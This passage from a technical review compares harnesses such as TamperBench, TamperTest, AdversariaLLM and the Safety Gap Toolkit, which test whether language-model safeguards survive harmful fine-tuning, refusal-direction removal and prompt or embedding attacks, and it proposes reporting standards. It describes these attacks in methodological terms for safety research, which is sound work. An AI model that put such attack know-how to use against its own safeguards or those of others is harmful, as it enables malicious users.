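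The 10% limit on accuracy loss is imprecise. In the preprint, the team measured accuracy on 140 questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces this error, but a trial near the limit can still pass or fail by chance. It is also unclear whether 10% means ten percentage points or a tenth of the original accuracy. A model that starts at 45% could fall to 35% in the first case but only to 40.5% in the second.

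MMLU-Pro is also only a stand-in for the abilities an attacker needs. In a revised version of the paper, the team applied several other tests to six models under eight attacks. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming mostly fell too. Scores fell by less on one of the two programming tests and on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. An attack that exceeds the MMLU-Pro limit may therefore leave much of that knowledge intact, and the harness would understate the danger by discarding that attack.

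### Results that changed between versions

In the revised version, every model has a worst-case score above 0.74, compared with above 0.68 in the preprint. These are average harmfulness scores, so 0.74 does not mean that the model complied with 74% of requests. The team made the attacks stronger between the two versions, increasing harmful fine-tuning from 64 examples to 1,350 and the share of harmful data in jailbreak-tuning from 2% to 100%.

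The revision also made one defence, Triplet, look less effective. In a conference abstract, Hossain and colleagues described it as often the most robust defence that preserves capability. Triplet trains a model to represent harmful prompts so similarly that it can't give detailed answers to them. In the preprint, it lowered the average score over malicious attacks by 0.25 compared with the undefended Llama, but the worst case by only 0.01. In the revised version, which calls the method CRL, the average falls only from 0.76 to 0.70 according to one of two judges. A change of judge may explain part of this, but Triplet's lead probably depended on weak fine-tuning attacks, which is not very surprising because its developers meant it to resist attacks through prompts and embeddings. Anyone who cites a TamperBench result should say which version it comes from.

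TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 in the revised version. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended Llama. Part of this loss came from the format of its replies, 22% of which left out the answer letter. When a language model graded the full replies instead, the TAR model's score rose to 0.24, still far below the undefended Llama's.

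This makes the 0.12 hard to interpret. StrongREJECT rewards specific and convincing answers, so a damaged model can score lower without refusing more often. The capability limit doesn't correct for this, because it compares the attacked TAR model with the same model before the attack. If the limit means ten percentage points, the TAR model could drop to 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, and still pass.

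### Opposite effects of post-training

Hossain and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, which the developers had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The table gives the average score over malicious attacks in the revised version, according to a fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
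| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

After tampering, the post-trained model was the less harmful of the two in all four Qwen3 pairs and the more harmful in all three Llama pairs. The differences at 8 billion parameters are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern was the same under a second judge, GPT-4o-mini with a written scoring guide.

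After tampering, the post-trained Llama models scored higher than the base models because their answers were better. Both refused at similar rates, so the scores don't show that Meta's safety training makes Llama easier to attack. The team also read ten replies per model. The unmodified 1B base model continued the text of the request in nine of its ten replies. After a fine-tuning attack, it answered directly in three, compared with seven for the attacked post-trained model. The base models' low scores therefore partly reflect their difficulty in answering any question. The post-trained Qwen3 models scored lower than their base versions because they refused more and gave worse answers, so safety training may have had some lasting effect there.

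### Safety scores that agree only partly

TamperBench also uses several metrics to measure safety. The revised version ranks 48 cases (six models, each under eight attacks) by how much each metric changed after tampering. The rank correlations between metrics ranged from 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of that size mean that two metrics put a random pair of cases in the same order only about 69% to 76% of the time, and switching metrics would reverse the order of the rest. Large effects should still appear under a different metric, but StrongREJECT alone is weak evidence for ranking defences with similar scores. Averaging the metrics would reduce some of the noise, but it would also hide cases where they measure different things, such as willingness to comply and answer quality.

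Models that became more harmful tended to lose more ability (the correlation between the changes in StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro was −0.39). But neither change predicts the other well, so a harness needs to measure both.

### Seeds, revisions and fresh prompts

Hossain and colleagues do not report repeating trials with other seeds, pinning models to a commit hash or scoring the selected run on fresh prompts. One usage example that comes with their code runs a single attack with fixed settings and one seed, and loads the model by name. Another starts a search of 50 trials, compared with 40 in the paper, and sets no seed.

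The missing repeats and the missing fresh prompts bias the worst-case score in opposite directions. A setting that failed with one seed may work with another, as it did in the re-evaluation of TAR, so using a single seed can make a model look too robust. Selecting the highest of 40 noisy scores without retesting that setting on fresh prompts makes the model look too vulnerable. If each score has a standard error of 0.02, the best of 40 equally effective settings will score about 0.04 too high on average. This bias should be similar for every model and largely cancel in comparisons, but it could matter for differences as small as Triplet's 0.01.

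The missing commit hashes cause the most trouble for TAR, because its developers released two biology checkpoints that behave very differently and a separate version meant to make models refuse. The paper says the team used the developers' released weights but doesn't name the checkpoint.

Closing these gaps would take little extra work. There are 168 selected runs, one for each fine-tuning attack on each model. Scoring them again on new prompts requires no further training, and repeating each with four new seeds would add 672 runs, increasing the total by 10%. Recording the hashes takes almost no effort.

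### Equal trials, unequal attacks

TamperBench gives every model the same number of trials, which prevents researchers from searching harder on models they expect to break. But 40 trials can amount to a strong attack on one model and a weak one on another.

Suppose a share *f* of the possible settings would break a model. If the search picked settings at random, the chance of finding one that works in 40 trials would be 1 − (1 − *f*)^40. This is 87% when *f* is 5% but only 33% when *f* is 1%. A defence that reduced the share from 5% to 1% would survive the test about two times in three, although an attacker who kept searching would soon get past it. Optuna should do better than random choice because it uses the results of earlier trials to choose new settings, but those results help little if nearly all the trials fail.

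The capability limit makes the searches even less equal. Optuna searches for the highest StrongREJECT score without considering MMLU-Pro, and the harness applies the limit only afterwards. If 30 of the 40 trials on one model stay within the limit but only 5 do on another, the harness reports the best of 30 scores for the first model and the best of 5 for the second. A fragile model could appear resistant simply because most of the attacks damaged it too much to count. The team could reduce this problem by including the limit in the search, so that Optuna concentrates on settings that preserve capability.

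Trials also differ in how much compute they use. In the revised version, a trial can last from 16 to 1,024 training steps, so 40 trials could take between 640 and 40,960 steps. The batch size is set per GPU, so the same configuration normally processes twice as many examples per step on two GPUs as on one.

More trials can't make up for a setting that the search never varies. The team tested this with a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, running 70 trials for each of three designs. The standard design, with 64 harmful examples, reached a StrongREJECT score of about 0.63. Letting the search use other training algorithms did not help, but increasing the data to 3,000 examples raised the best scores to about 0.70. More trials with 64 examples would probably not have produced this improvement.

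The embedding attack used one borrowed configuration, with no search for a better one, because a single run takes several times as much compute as a fine-tuning trial. In the preprint, it had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This may mean that embedding attacks are weaker, or only that the configuration did not suit these models.

Equal trial counts are still a reasonable default, and far better than the unrecorded tuning behind many published comparisons. Researchers can check whether the search was long enough by plotting each model's best score so far against the number of trials. If, after 40 trials, that score has levelled off for the undefended model but is still rising for the defended one, the comparison favours the defence.

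### Scoring throughout fine-tuning

TamperBench scores a model only at the end of each trial. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead tests the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps resists tampering better than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state.

Their harness measures safety as the error rate on the biology part of WMDP, and capability as the average accuracy on three general tests. It multiplies the two at each checkpoint and adds up the results over the attack:

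TRI = ∫ Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*) d*t*.

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and *t* is the number of training steps. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so the team must have divided by the length of the attack, although the formula omits this step. The multiplication prevents a model that has become useless from getting a high score.

But the TRI doesn't measure how much a model changes. If an undefended model has the same accuracy *x* on hazardous biology and on general questions, its score is *x*(1 − *x*). A model with 50% accuracy scores 0.25 and one with 70% scores 0.21, so the more capable model appears less resistant to tampering even though neither has a safeguard to remove. This may help explain why an ordinary model, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, came first among the eleven models, ahead of all three with published defences. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that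 its carefully chosen training data made it robust.

TAR's result is even harder to trust. Its average safety over the attack was 0.917, which implies an accuracy of about 8% on WMDP, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average capability, 0.144, is also below what guessing would give on most of the questions. Most likely, the model often failed to produce a recognisable answer, and the harness counted this as both safe and incapable. Qi and colleagues instead used the probabilities of the answer letters, and found 55% accuracy on MMLU for the same checkpoint. They also found serious damage to its writing, so TAR probably deserves a poor rating, but the TRI does not show how much of the loss comes from the answer format. The paper also gives two values for TAR's TRI, 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text.

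Small differences in TRI mean little. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training (LAT) scored 0.321, and the undefended baseline scored 0.316. Halving the batch size moved the baseline's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between the two models. The baseline was Llama 3.1, a later release, so the models differed in more than the defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed call the TRI stable because 0.022 is small compared with the range across all models. It may be stable enough to separate the best models from the worst, but these scores do not justify the claim that LAT outperforms the baseline.

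They also report that models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack. Each test used 100 questions, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so some of these recoveries may be noise. Even if a recovery is real, an attacker could save the model at its most harmful checkpoint. Because the TRI averages over checkpoints, it reflects the effort an attack requires more than the worst outcome.

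### Prompts, embeddings and computing budgets

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolkit with twelve attack algorithms, none of which fine-tunes the model or otherwise changes its weights. Most work through prompts, and a few alter the input embeddings. The toolkit provides data for computing a refusal direction, but none of the listed attacks steers activations. A researcher could fine-tune a model elsewhere and load the result, but the toolkit would have no record of how the fine-tuning was done.

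It tracks computation in more detail than the other harnesses. For every attack, it records the number of queries, the running time and the number of arithmetic operations, and it separates the computation used to find the attack from the computation used to sample responses. A single total would hide the difference between attacks that search for a long time and then need one response, and attacks that hardly search but sample thousands of responses. The same separation would be useful for fine-tuning attacks, where an attacker trains the model once and can then use it as often as they like.

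The toolkit also saves the exact sequence of tokens or embeddings that the model received at every step. Some chat templates insert the current date, so even with a fixed seed, the same code sends a different prompt the next day. With the saved sequence, another group can see the change and restore the original input. *AdversariaLLM* warns that the results of its deterministic runs may still vary slightly on other hardware or with other batch sizes.

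A companion package, JudgeZoo, collects 13 published judges and can be used without the rest of the toolkit. It warns users when their settings, such as the underlying language model, differ from those in the original paper. Two groups can use it to score the same saved replies with the same judge, or one group can check whether its conclusion holds with a different judge, but the package doesn't establish which judge is right.

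### Compliance multiplied by knowledge

The Safety Gap Toolkit is designed to estimate what a model could do for a malicious user once its safeguards are gone. Dombrowski and colleagues provide two ways to remove them. Users can fine-tune the model on the 51 harmful examples supplied, or remove the refusal direction from the weights. The second method uses the same idea as activation steering but makes the change permanent, and it needs no training. The team found that it preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than fine-tuning.

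Compliance is measured with 1,111 open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A language model wrote the requests, which are published without answers. Knowledge is measured by accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless to answer. The safety gap is the increase in the product of compliance rate and accuracy when the safeguards are removed.

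The product is only a rough estimate of how often a harmful request gets a correct answer, because the two rates come from different questions. If a model complies with half of all requests and could correctly answer half of all requests, the product is 0.25, but the true share could be anywhere from zero, if it complies only with requests it would get wrong, to 0.5, if it complies only with those it would get right. Guessing also inflates the product, since a model that always complies but has no relevant knowledge would score about 0.25.

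Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widens with model size in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The gap can widen even if larger models' safeguards are no weaker. If fine-tuning raises compliance from 5% to 95% in every model, the gap is 0.9 times the model's accuracy, which grows as models learn more. The result means that the same safeguard failure has worse consequences in a more capable model. For a developer deciding whether to release the weights, this arguably matters more than whether larger models have weaker safeguards.

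### What each harness leaves open

All four harnesses let users add models and tests, so readers can tell from a harness's name what comparison was run only if the user kept its standard settings.

| Harness | What the attacks change | What the standard set-up fixes | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TamperBench | Weights; input embeddings in one attack | Attack data, search ranges, StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro as main measures | Models, attacks, number of trials, capability limit |
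| TamperTest | Weights | Full fine-tuning, the TRI formula | Models, attack data, tests, learning rate, batch size, checkpoints |
| AdversariaLLM | Prompts and input embeddings | Corrected templates, handling of tokens, records of inputs and computation | Models, number format, attacks, prompts, judge, sampling |
| Safety Gap Toolkit | Weights | Compliance multiplied by accuracy, scoring by letter probability | Models, removal method, training data, questions |

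None of the four harnesses includes an attack that steers activations while the model generates text. SteeringSafety and AxBench cover steering, but they don't test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning. To claim general tamper resistance, a developer would currently have to combine several harnesses that use different prompts and scores. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* partly fills this gap by testing three models, including one with a self-destruction defence, against training-free changes to prompts and internal representations.

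### Faults in the software itself

Shared code can also spread mistakes. A bug in a harness can affect every paper that uses it, and those papers may agree with each other because they share the error. Comparing papers is more likely to reveal a bug when each group writes its own attack.

*AdversariaLLM* lists faults that would produce no error message in widely used tools. One is in the filter that removes token sequences no ordinary user could type. Existing tools checked only the attack string, but its first or last characters can merge with the neighbouring text to form different tokens. Checking the whole conversation caught a further 2% of candidates in 3,000 attack runs, and the problem affected 94% of the runs.

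Another fault affects any attack whose outputs the harness generates in batches. When prompts in a batch have different lengths, the standard generation routine can produce quite different text than it would if each prompt were run alone, even with greedy decoding. For Llama 3.1 8B, 19% of the standard routine's batched replies matched the single-prompt version over 256 tokens, compared with 71% for the toolkit's own routine. The developers say the differences are much larger than rounding errors would explain. A researcher could mistake them for an effect of fine-tuning if the attacked and unattacked models ran with different batch sizes.

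Defences are at least as easy to get wrong. TamperBench includes new implementations of seven defences, which Hossain and colleagues checked against published results where they could. Their version of Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score of an attacked Llama 2 model from 0.18 to 0.03. Their TAR had a much smaller effect, reducing the average over five attacks from 0.760 to 0.717. RSN-Tune, which is meant to prevent accidental damage, showed no benefit, but neither did its developers' code, so the new implementation is probably not the cause.

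The harness also offers a variant of TAR, taken from another team's code, that simulates an attack of one training step instead of the 64 steps in the original TAR code. In a paper, "TAR in TamperBench" could therefore refer to the developers' released weights, the new implementation or this much weaker variant.

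## Reporting practices and their costs

Readers who find "TAR in TamperBench" in a results table have to guess which of three variants the researchers ran. Researchers could prevent this by publishing a structured record with every result. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a standard form, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* usefully treat a blank field as a claim the evaluators did not make. Official guidance is at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* to request comments on a draft in early 2026. *Best Practice* (2026), from the AAIMES Network of nine countries and the European Union, excludes adversarial testing, so researchers who attack models have to adapt it.

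### A record for one invented result

Suppose researchers fine-tune an invented model, Wren-8B-Chat, to make it comply with harmful requests. They try 40 configurations on 60 development requests and choose the best. They then rerun it with five new seeds and test the five resulting models on 300 other requests. The success rates are 51%, 58%, 62%, 65% and 74%, a mean of 62%, compared with 4% before the attack. Their record might look like this:

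| Item | Invented entry | Error another group could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | Repository, full commit hash, download date | The groups tested different files |
| Chat template | Full text, system message, token sequence for one harmless prompt | A missing system message or a misplaced blank |
| Numerical format | BF16 in training and testing | A difference due to compression |
| Software and hardware | Library versions, GPU type and number, total batch size | A software fault, or a batch that doubled on two GPUs |
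| Intervention | LoRA fine-tuning; hashes of the restricted data and settings | Altered settings, or test requests in the training data |
| Search budget | 40 configurations, one run each; 90 GPU-hours including the final runs | A shorter search in the rerun |
| Seeds | All five, with a result for each | A lucky run presented as typical |
| Episode rules | One turn, one attempt, full reply, sampling settings | Extra attempts or cut-off replies |
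| Judge | Commit hash, instructions, cut-off score, 100 replies checked by hand | A changed judge, or one that misreads the attacked model's style |
| Capability loss | Accuracy on 1,000 general questions fell from 46% to 43% | An attack that mostly broke the model |
| Raw scores | 1,800 rows with request number, seed and judge score | Wrong averages or missing replies |

The researchers could have reported a success rate of 75% instead of 62%. The chosen configuration succeeded on 45 of the 60 development requests, partly because they had selected it for its score on those requests. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to label every log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes it harder to confuse the two figures.

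The raw scores are probably the most useful item to publish. Other groups can use them to recompute the averages, try another cut-off or compare two attacks prompt by prompt. Beyer and colleagues warn that others may be unable to exactly reproduce their comparison of two judges, because rare failures affected such a large experiment. With saved scores, readers could check the calculations without repeating the runs.

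The group should also keep a copy of the model's files. Even a complete-looking record can't reveal tuning that the researchers left out.

### Documenting a sensitive attack

A complete record of an effective attack would also show readers how to carry it out. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network therefore suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and for developers. It advises evaluators to withhold from the public anything that could help people misuse a model, but still to describe the data and methods in general terms.

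For Wren, the public version could include the type of attack, the computing budget, the success rates, the capability loss and the scores, with an arbitrary number in place of each request. Apart from the developer, only vetted researchers would get the training data, exact settings, modified weights and harmful replies. The developer should get them, although this helps less than with a hosted model, because the developer can fix only future releases.

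Publishing hashes of the restricted files lets anyone who later gains access confirm that the files are unchanged. A short file, such as a single prompt, needs a secret random string added before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider could hash likely guesses until one matched.

For the study of probes, Schwarz released the saved scores, as well as stored activations that other researchers can use to refit some of the probes. Schwarz warns that releasing activations, even without text, carries some risk that somebody could reconstruct the withheld requests.

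Readers of a partial record still have to trust the people who produced it. A vetted second group could reduce the need for that trust by rerunning the attack and publishing only the success rate it measured.

### The evidence behind the recommendations

Beyer and colleagues recommend changes at every stage of an evaluation. They support some with their own experiments and others with calculations, earlier studies or argument.

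| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Standardise and report templates, token handling and numerical format | Experiments with GCG; strong for the system message and token alignment, weak for numerical format |
| Use several judges and check about 100 replies by hand | Experiment with two judges on over 5 million replies, plus a reanalysis of human labels |
| Avoid one fixed target phrase for every model | Small experiment with one harmless prompt |
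| Compare attacks at equal effort or equal success | One experiment with GCG, otherwise argument |
| Use larger datasets and report uncertainty | Calculation |
| Sample several replies instead of using greedy decoding | Other researchers' results |
| Test refusal of harmless requests alongside safety | Other researchers' results and argument |
| Provide development sets, release new test sets regularly and make guidelines mandatory | Argument |

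In Guan and colleagues' comparison on the 250 harmless prompts of XSTest, o1 avoided unnecessary refusals 92.8% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.8%. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so this dataset alone could not show that o1 refused less often.

The experiments show that the problems exist, but not how well the proposed remedies work. The researchers did not test whether checking 100 replies is enough to correct for a judge's bias. They also used greedy decoding in their experiments, although they recommend against it. Their case for sampling is still sound, since people normally use chat models with some randomness. The support for all these recommendations is less direct for fine-tuning and steering.

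### Success against effort

Researchers often report one success rate per attack, at whatever budget gave the best result. Beyer and colleagues found that this can make GCG seem to need more compute than it does. People usually run it for its full default number of steps, but it reached substantial success rates with far fewer.

A curve of success against effort avoids the problem. Here are two invented attacks on the same model:

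| GPU-hours | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 45% | 20% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 58% | 80% |

With effort fixed at 4 GPU-hours, attack X's success rate is 25 points higher than Y's, but at 64 GPU-hours it is 22 points lower. Researchers can also fix the success rate and compare the effort. X reaches 50% somewhere between 4 and 16 GPU-hours, while Y needs 16. If a paper reported X after 4 GPU-hours and Y after 64, readers could not tell which attack was better, because neither effort nor success would match. Such a comparison is informative only if one attack achieves a higher success rate with less effort.

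Effort should include the search for good settings as well as the final run. For a random search, the logged trials already contain most of the curve. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores of *n* trials in ascending order, the expected best score from *k* of them, chosen at random, is

Σᵢ *s*ᵢ C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1)/C(*n*, *k*).

Each fraction is the probability that trial *i* is the best of the *k*. This formula doesn't suit a program like Optuna, whose later trials depend on earlier ones. It also doesn't correct for chance in each score, so the selected settings still need to be tested on fresh prompts. To plot success against training time, researchers need separate short and long runs, not checkpoints from one long run.

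A single number can sometimes replace the curve. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) suggests the expected cost per success. If an attempt costs $20 and works 10% of the time, a success costs $200 on average. An attempt that costs $150 and works 60% of the time averages $250 per success, so the less reliable attack is cheaper. This assumes attempts are independent and the attacker can recognise a success.

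If performance is still rising at the largest token budget tested, the result is a lower bound. OpenAI cites cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

### The same set-up or the strongest one

OpenAI asks evaluators to choose their set-up according to the claim they want to make. The guidance mainly concerns agents, and its term "harness" means the same as "agent framework" in earlier sections.

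In a controlled comparison, evaluators fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and run every system in the same framework or in a standard set of frameworks chosen beforehand. The result supports the claim that one system outperforms another under those conditions, but it doesn't show the most that either can do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the framework condensed earlier steps and kept the relevant context, so a shared framework without this feature would have understated its ability.

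To find out what a system can do, evaluators give it the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. Success is evidence that the system has the ability. If evaluators compare two systems, each with its own optimised set-up, they should say so, because any difference in results may come from the set-ups.

Claims about a safeguard need to be based on tests against the strongest attack that the relevant kind of adversary could credibly mount within a stated budget. OpenAI warns that testing with a weak attack can miss a serious vulnerability, and that assuming an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate one.

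Running one fine-tuning recipe against two defences is a controlled comparison that shows which defence better withstands that recipe. But a developer who claims that a defence resists any attacker with 100 GPU-hours has to test attacks tuned to that defence. To rank two defences by their resistance to such attackers, researchers should fix the budget and the scoring but let the attack settings differ. The AAIMES Network similarly wants evaluators to score every model in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the goal is to find out what each model can do.

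OpenAI, which has an interest in how outsiders test its models, asks them to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its own coding agent. It also names the open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared framework for comparing systems. A Codex baseline is reasonable for OpenAI's models, but using Codex to compare them with competitors' models is riskier, because Lasso Security's tests suggest that one company's framework can severely impair another company's model.

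### Reproducing a known result first

Before reporting new results, a group could test its set-up by reproducing a known result on a pinned model, within a tolerance stated in advance. Some researchers already do something close to this. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published RepNoise results with the developers' code before they shuffled the data, so they could attribute the later change in results to the shuffling. Hossain and colleagues compared their versions of several defences with published results. According to OpenAI, the evaluation group METR re-evaluated models under its new set-up when it moved to new software and a larger set of tasks.

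The AAIMES Network recommends a small trial run to check whether a model's scores broadly agree with those published by its developer or others, but gives no numerical tolerance. The trial can reveal a faulty template, unintended compression or a bug in the software that runs the model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that turns published attacks into working code, includes instructions for auditing the code against the paper and writing a test with the paper's settings. The sample test script uses only one prompt, so it can show that the code runs but not that it reproduces a success rate.

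A sensible tolerance depends on which part of the experiment a second group repeats. With the Wren record, the group should get exactly the same tokens from the harmless test prompt. The judge should give nearly identical scores to the saved replies. The unattacked model should comply with 4% of the 300 requests, give or take 3 percentage points.

The attack needs a much wider tolerance. The five published runs have a mean of 62% and a standard deviation of 8.5 points. Assuming roughly normal variation, a single new run should fall between about 36% and 88% in 95% of cases, so a group that got 38% from one run would have no good reason to suspect a mistake. If the group repeated the attack with five seeds, its mean should fall within about 12 points of the published one.

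A result inside that range is weak evidence that the two set-ups are equivalent, because small studies have wide ranges. To have an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal set-ups differ by less than 10 points, each group would need about 14 runs. It takes less compute to check the tokens, the judge and the unattacked model strictly, and use a few attack runs to catch large errors.

### Whether smaller groups can afford it

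The strongest practical objection to these standards is the amount of computation they require. A GCG test with 500 requests needs 128 million forward passes, compared with 12.8 million for 50 requests. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that large tests could exclude academic groups and slow research. They cite a study that needed only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. They also point out that machine learning has progressed despite flawed measures, and that improvements on one image dataset often carry over to others. This progress seems less reassuring for security, where attackers look for the cases that a test missed.

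Small tests can also create extra work for other researchers. When every group selects its own prompts, the next group has to rerun all the earlier attacks on its selection before it can compare results.

Repeating the training in a fine-tuning attack takes a lot of compute, but enlarging the test set takes little, because each extra prompt needs only a reply and a judgement. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 34 GPU-hours, so five seeds would take about 170. Researchers can reduce this by searching with one seed per configuration and repeating only the configurations they select. If they only want to refute a claim that a defence always holds, they can also stop once an attack has clearly succeeded, though the developer who makes that claim has to do more work.

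Beyer and colleagues propose that each dataset come with a small, fixed development set for quick experiments, while researchers use the full set for their main claims. Quick experiments would then at least all use the same small set. Beyer and colleagues warn, however, that reviewers could start to accept development results as sufficient.

The AAIMES Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. With 300 harmful requests, this would leave only 60 to 90 for the final test, with a margin of error of 10 to 13 points. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers matter more. For attack datasets of this size, a smaller tuning share seems better.

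Better statistical methods can save some computation. In its report AI 800-3, NIST finds that a statistical model that accounts for differences between test items measures uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. The evidence comes from simulations and from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Such methods make better use of existing data but don't replace repeated attack runs.

### Shared toolkits and fixed tests

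Many researchers write their own attack code even though shared toolkits exist. In the experience of Beyer and colleagues, researchers find the toolkits inflexible, unreliable and so complex that problems are hard to see. Nobody guarantees long-term maintenance, partly because academia gives little credit for it. A researcher who builds a new method on an abandoned toolkit may have to rewrite the method later.

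Groups could avoid much of this by sharing evaluation records instead of software. Two groups can use different code if they save their inputs, replies and scores in a common format and reproduce the same reference result. Independent programs are also less likely to share a bug. Writing separate code is more work for each group, so a maintained toolkit is still attractive for standard attacks and judges.

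When the tests are fixed, developers may also tune their defences to them, deliberately or not, and such defences can fail against other attacks, as R2D2 did against PAIR. Beyer and colleagues suggest using separate data for training and testing, with new test sets perhaps every quarter. New sets make results from different years harder to compare, so evaluators would have to rerun a few old baselines on each one.

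Evaluators can also keep tests secret. The AAIMES Network argues that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of the test data, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training examples. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, initially for models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

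To test tamper resistance, evaluators need to hold back attacks as well as prompts. A defence that blocks one fine-tuning method may also block it on new prompts, yet fail against another method. Evaluators could keep some fine-tuning and steering attacks secret, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its prompt attack in the study by Che and colleagues. Held-out attacks gradually lose their value as developers learn from the results. They also don't replace attacks designed for each defence, so passing a fixed suite should be a minimum requirement.

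Researchers have little incentive to do this work unless journals and conferences ask for it. Beyer and colleagues want each subfield to have mandatory guidelines and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. Michaelov and colleagues ask reviewers to treat information about model versions as a necessary part of the methods section, and editors to consider a checklist. Demanding the same number of runs from everyone could shut out groups with little computing power. Reviewers could instead require the record from everyone, which takes few resources, and ask for more seeds and larger tests only when a paper's claim needs them. A paper with 50 requests and one seed could then report a promising new attack, but not claim a 5-point lead over an existing one.
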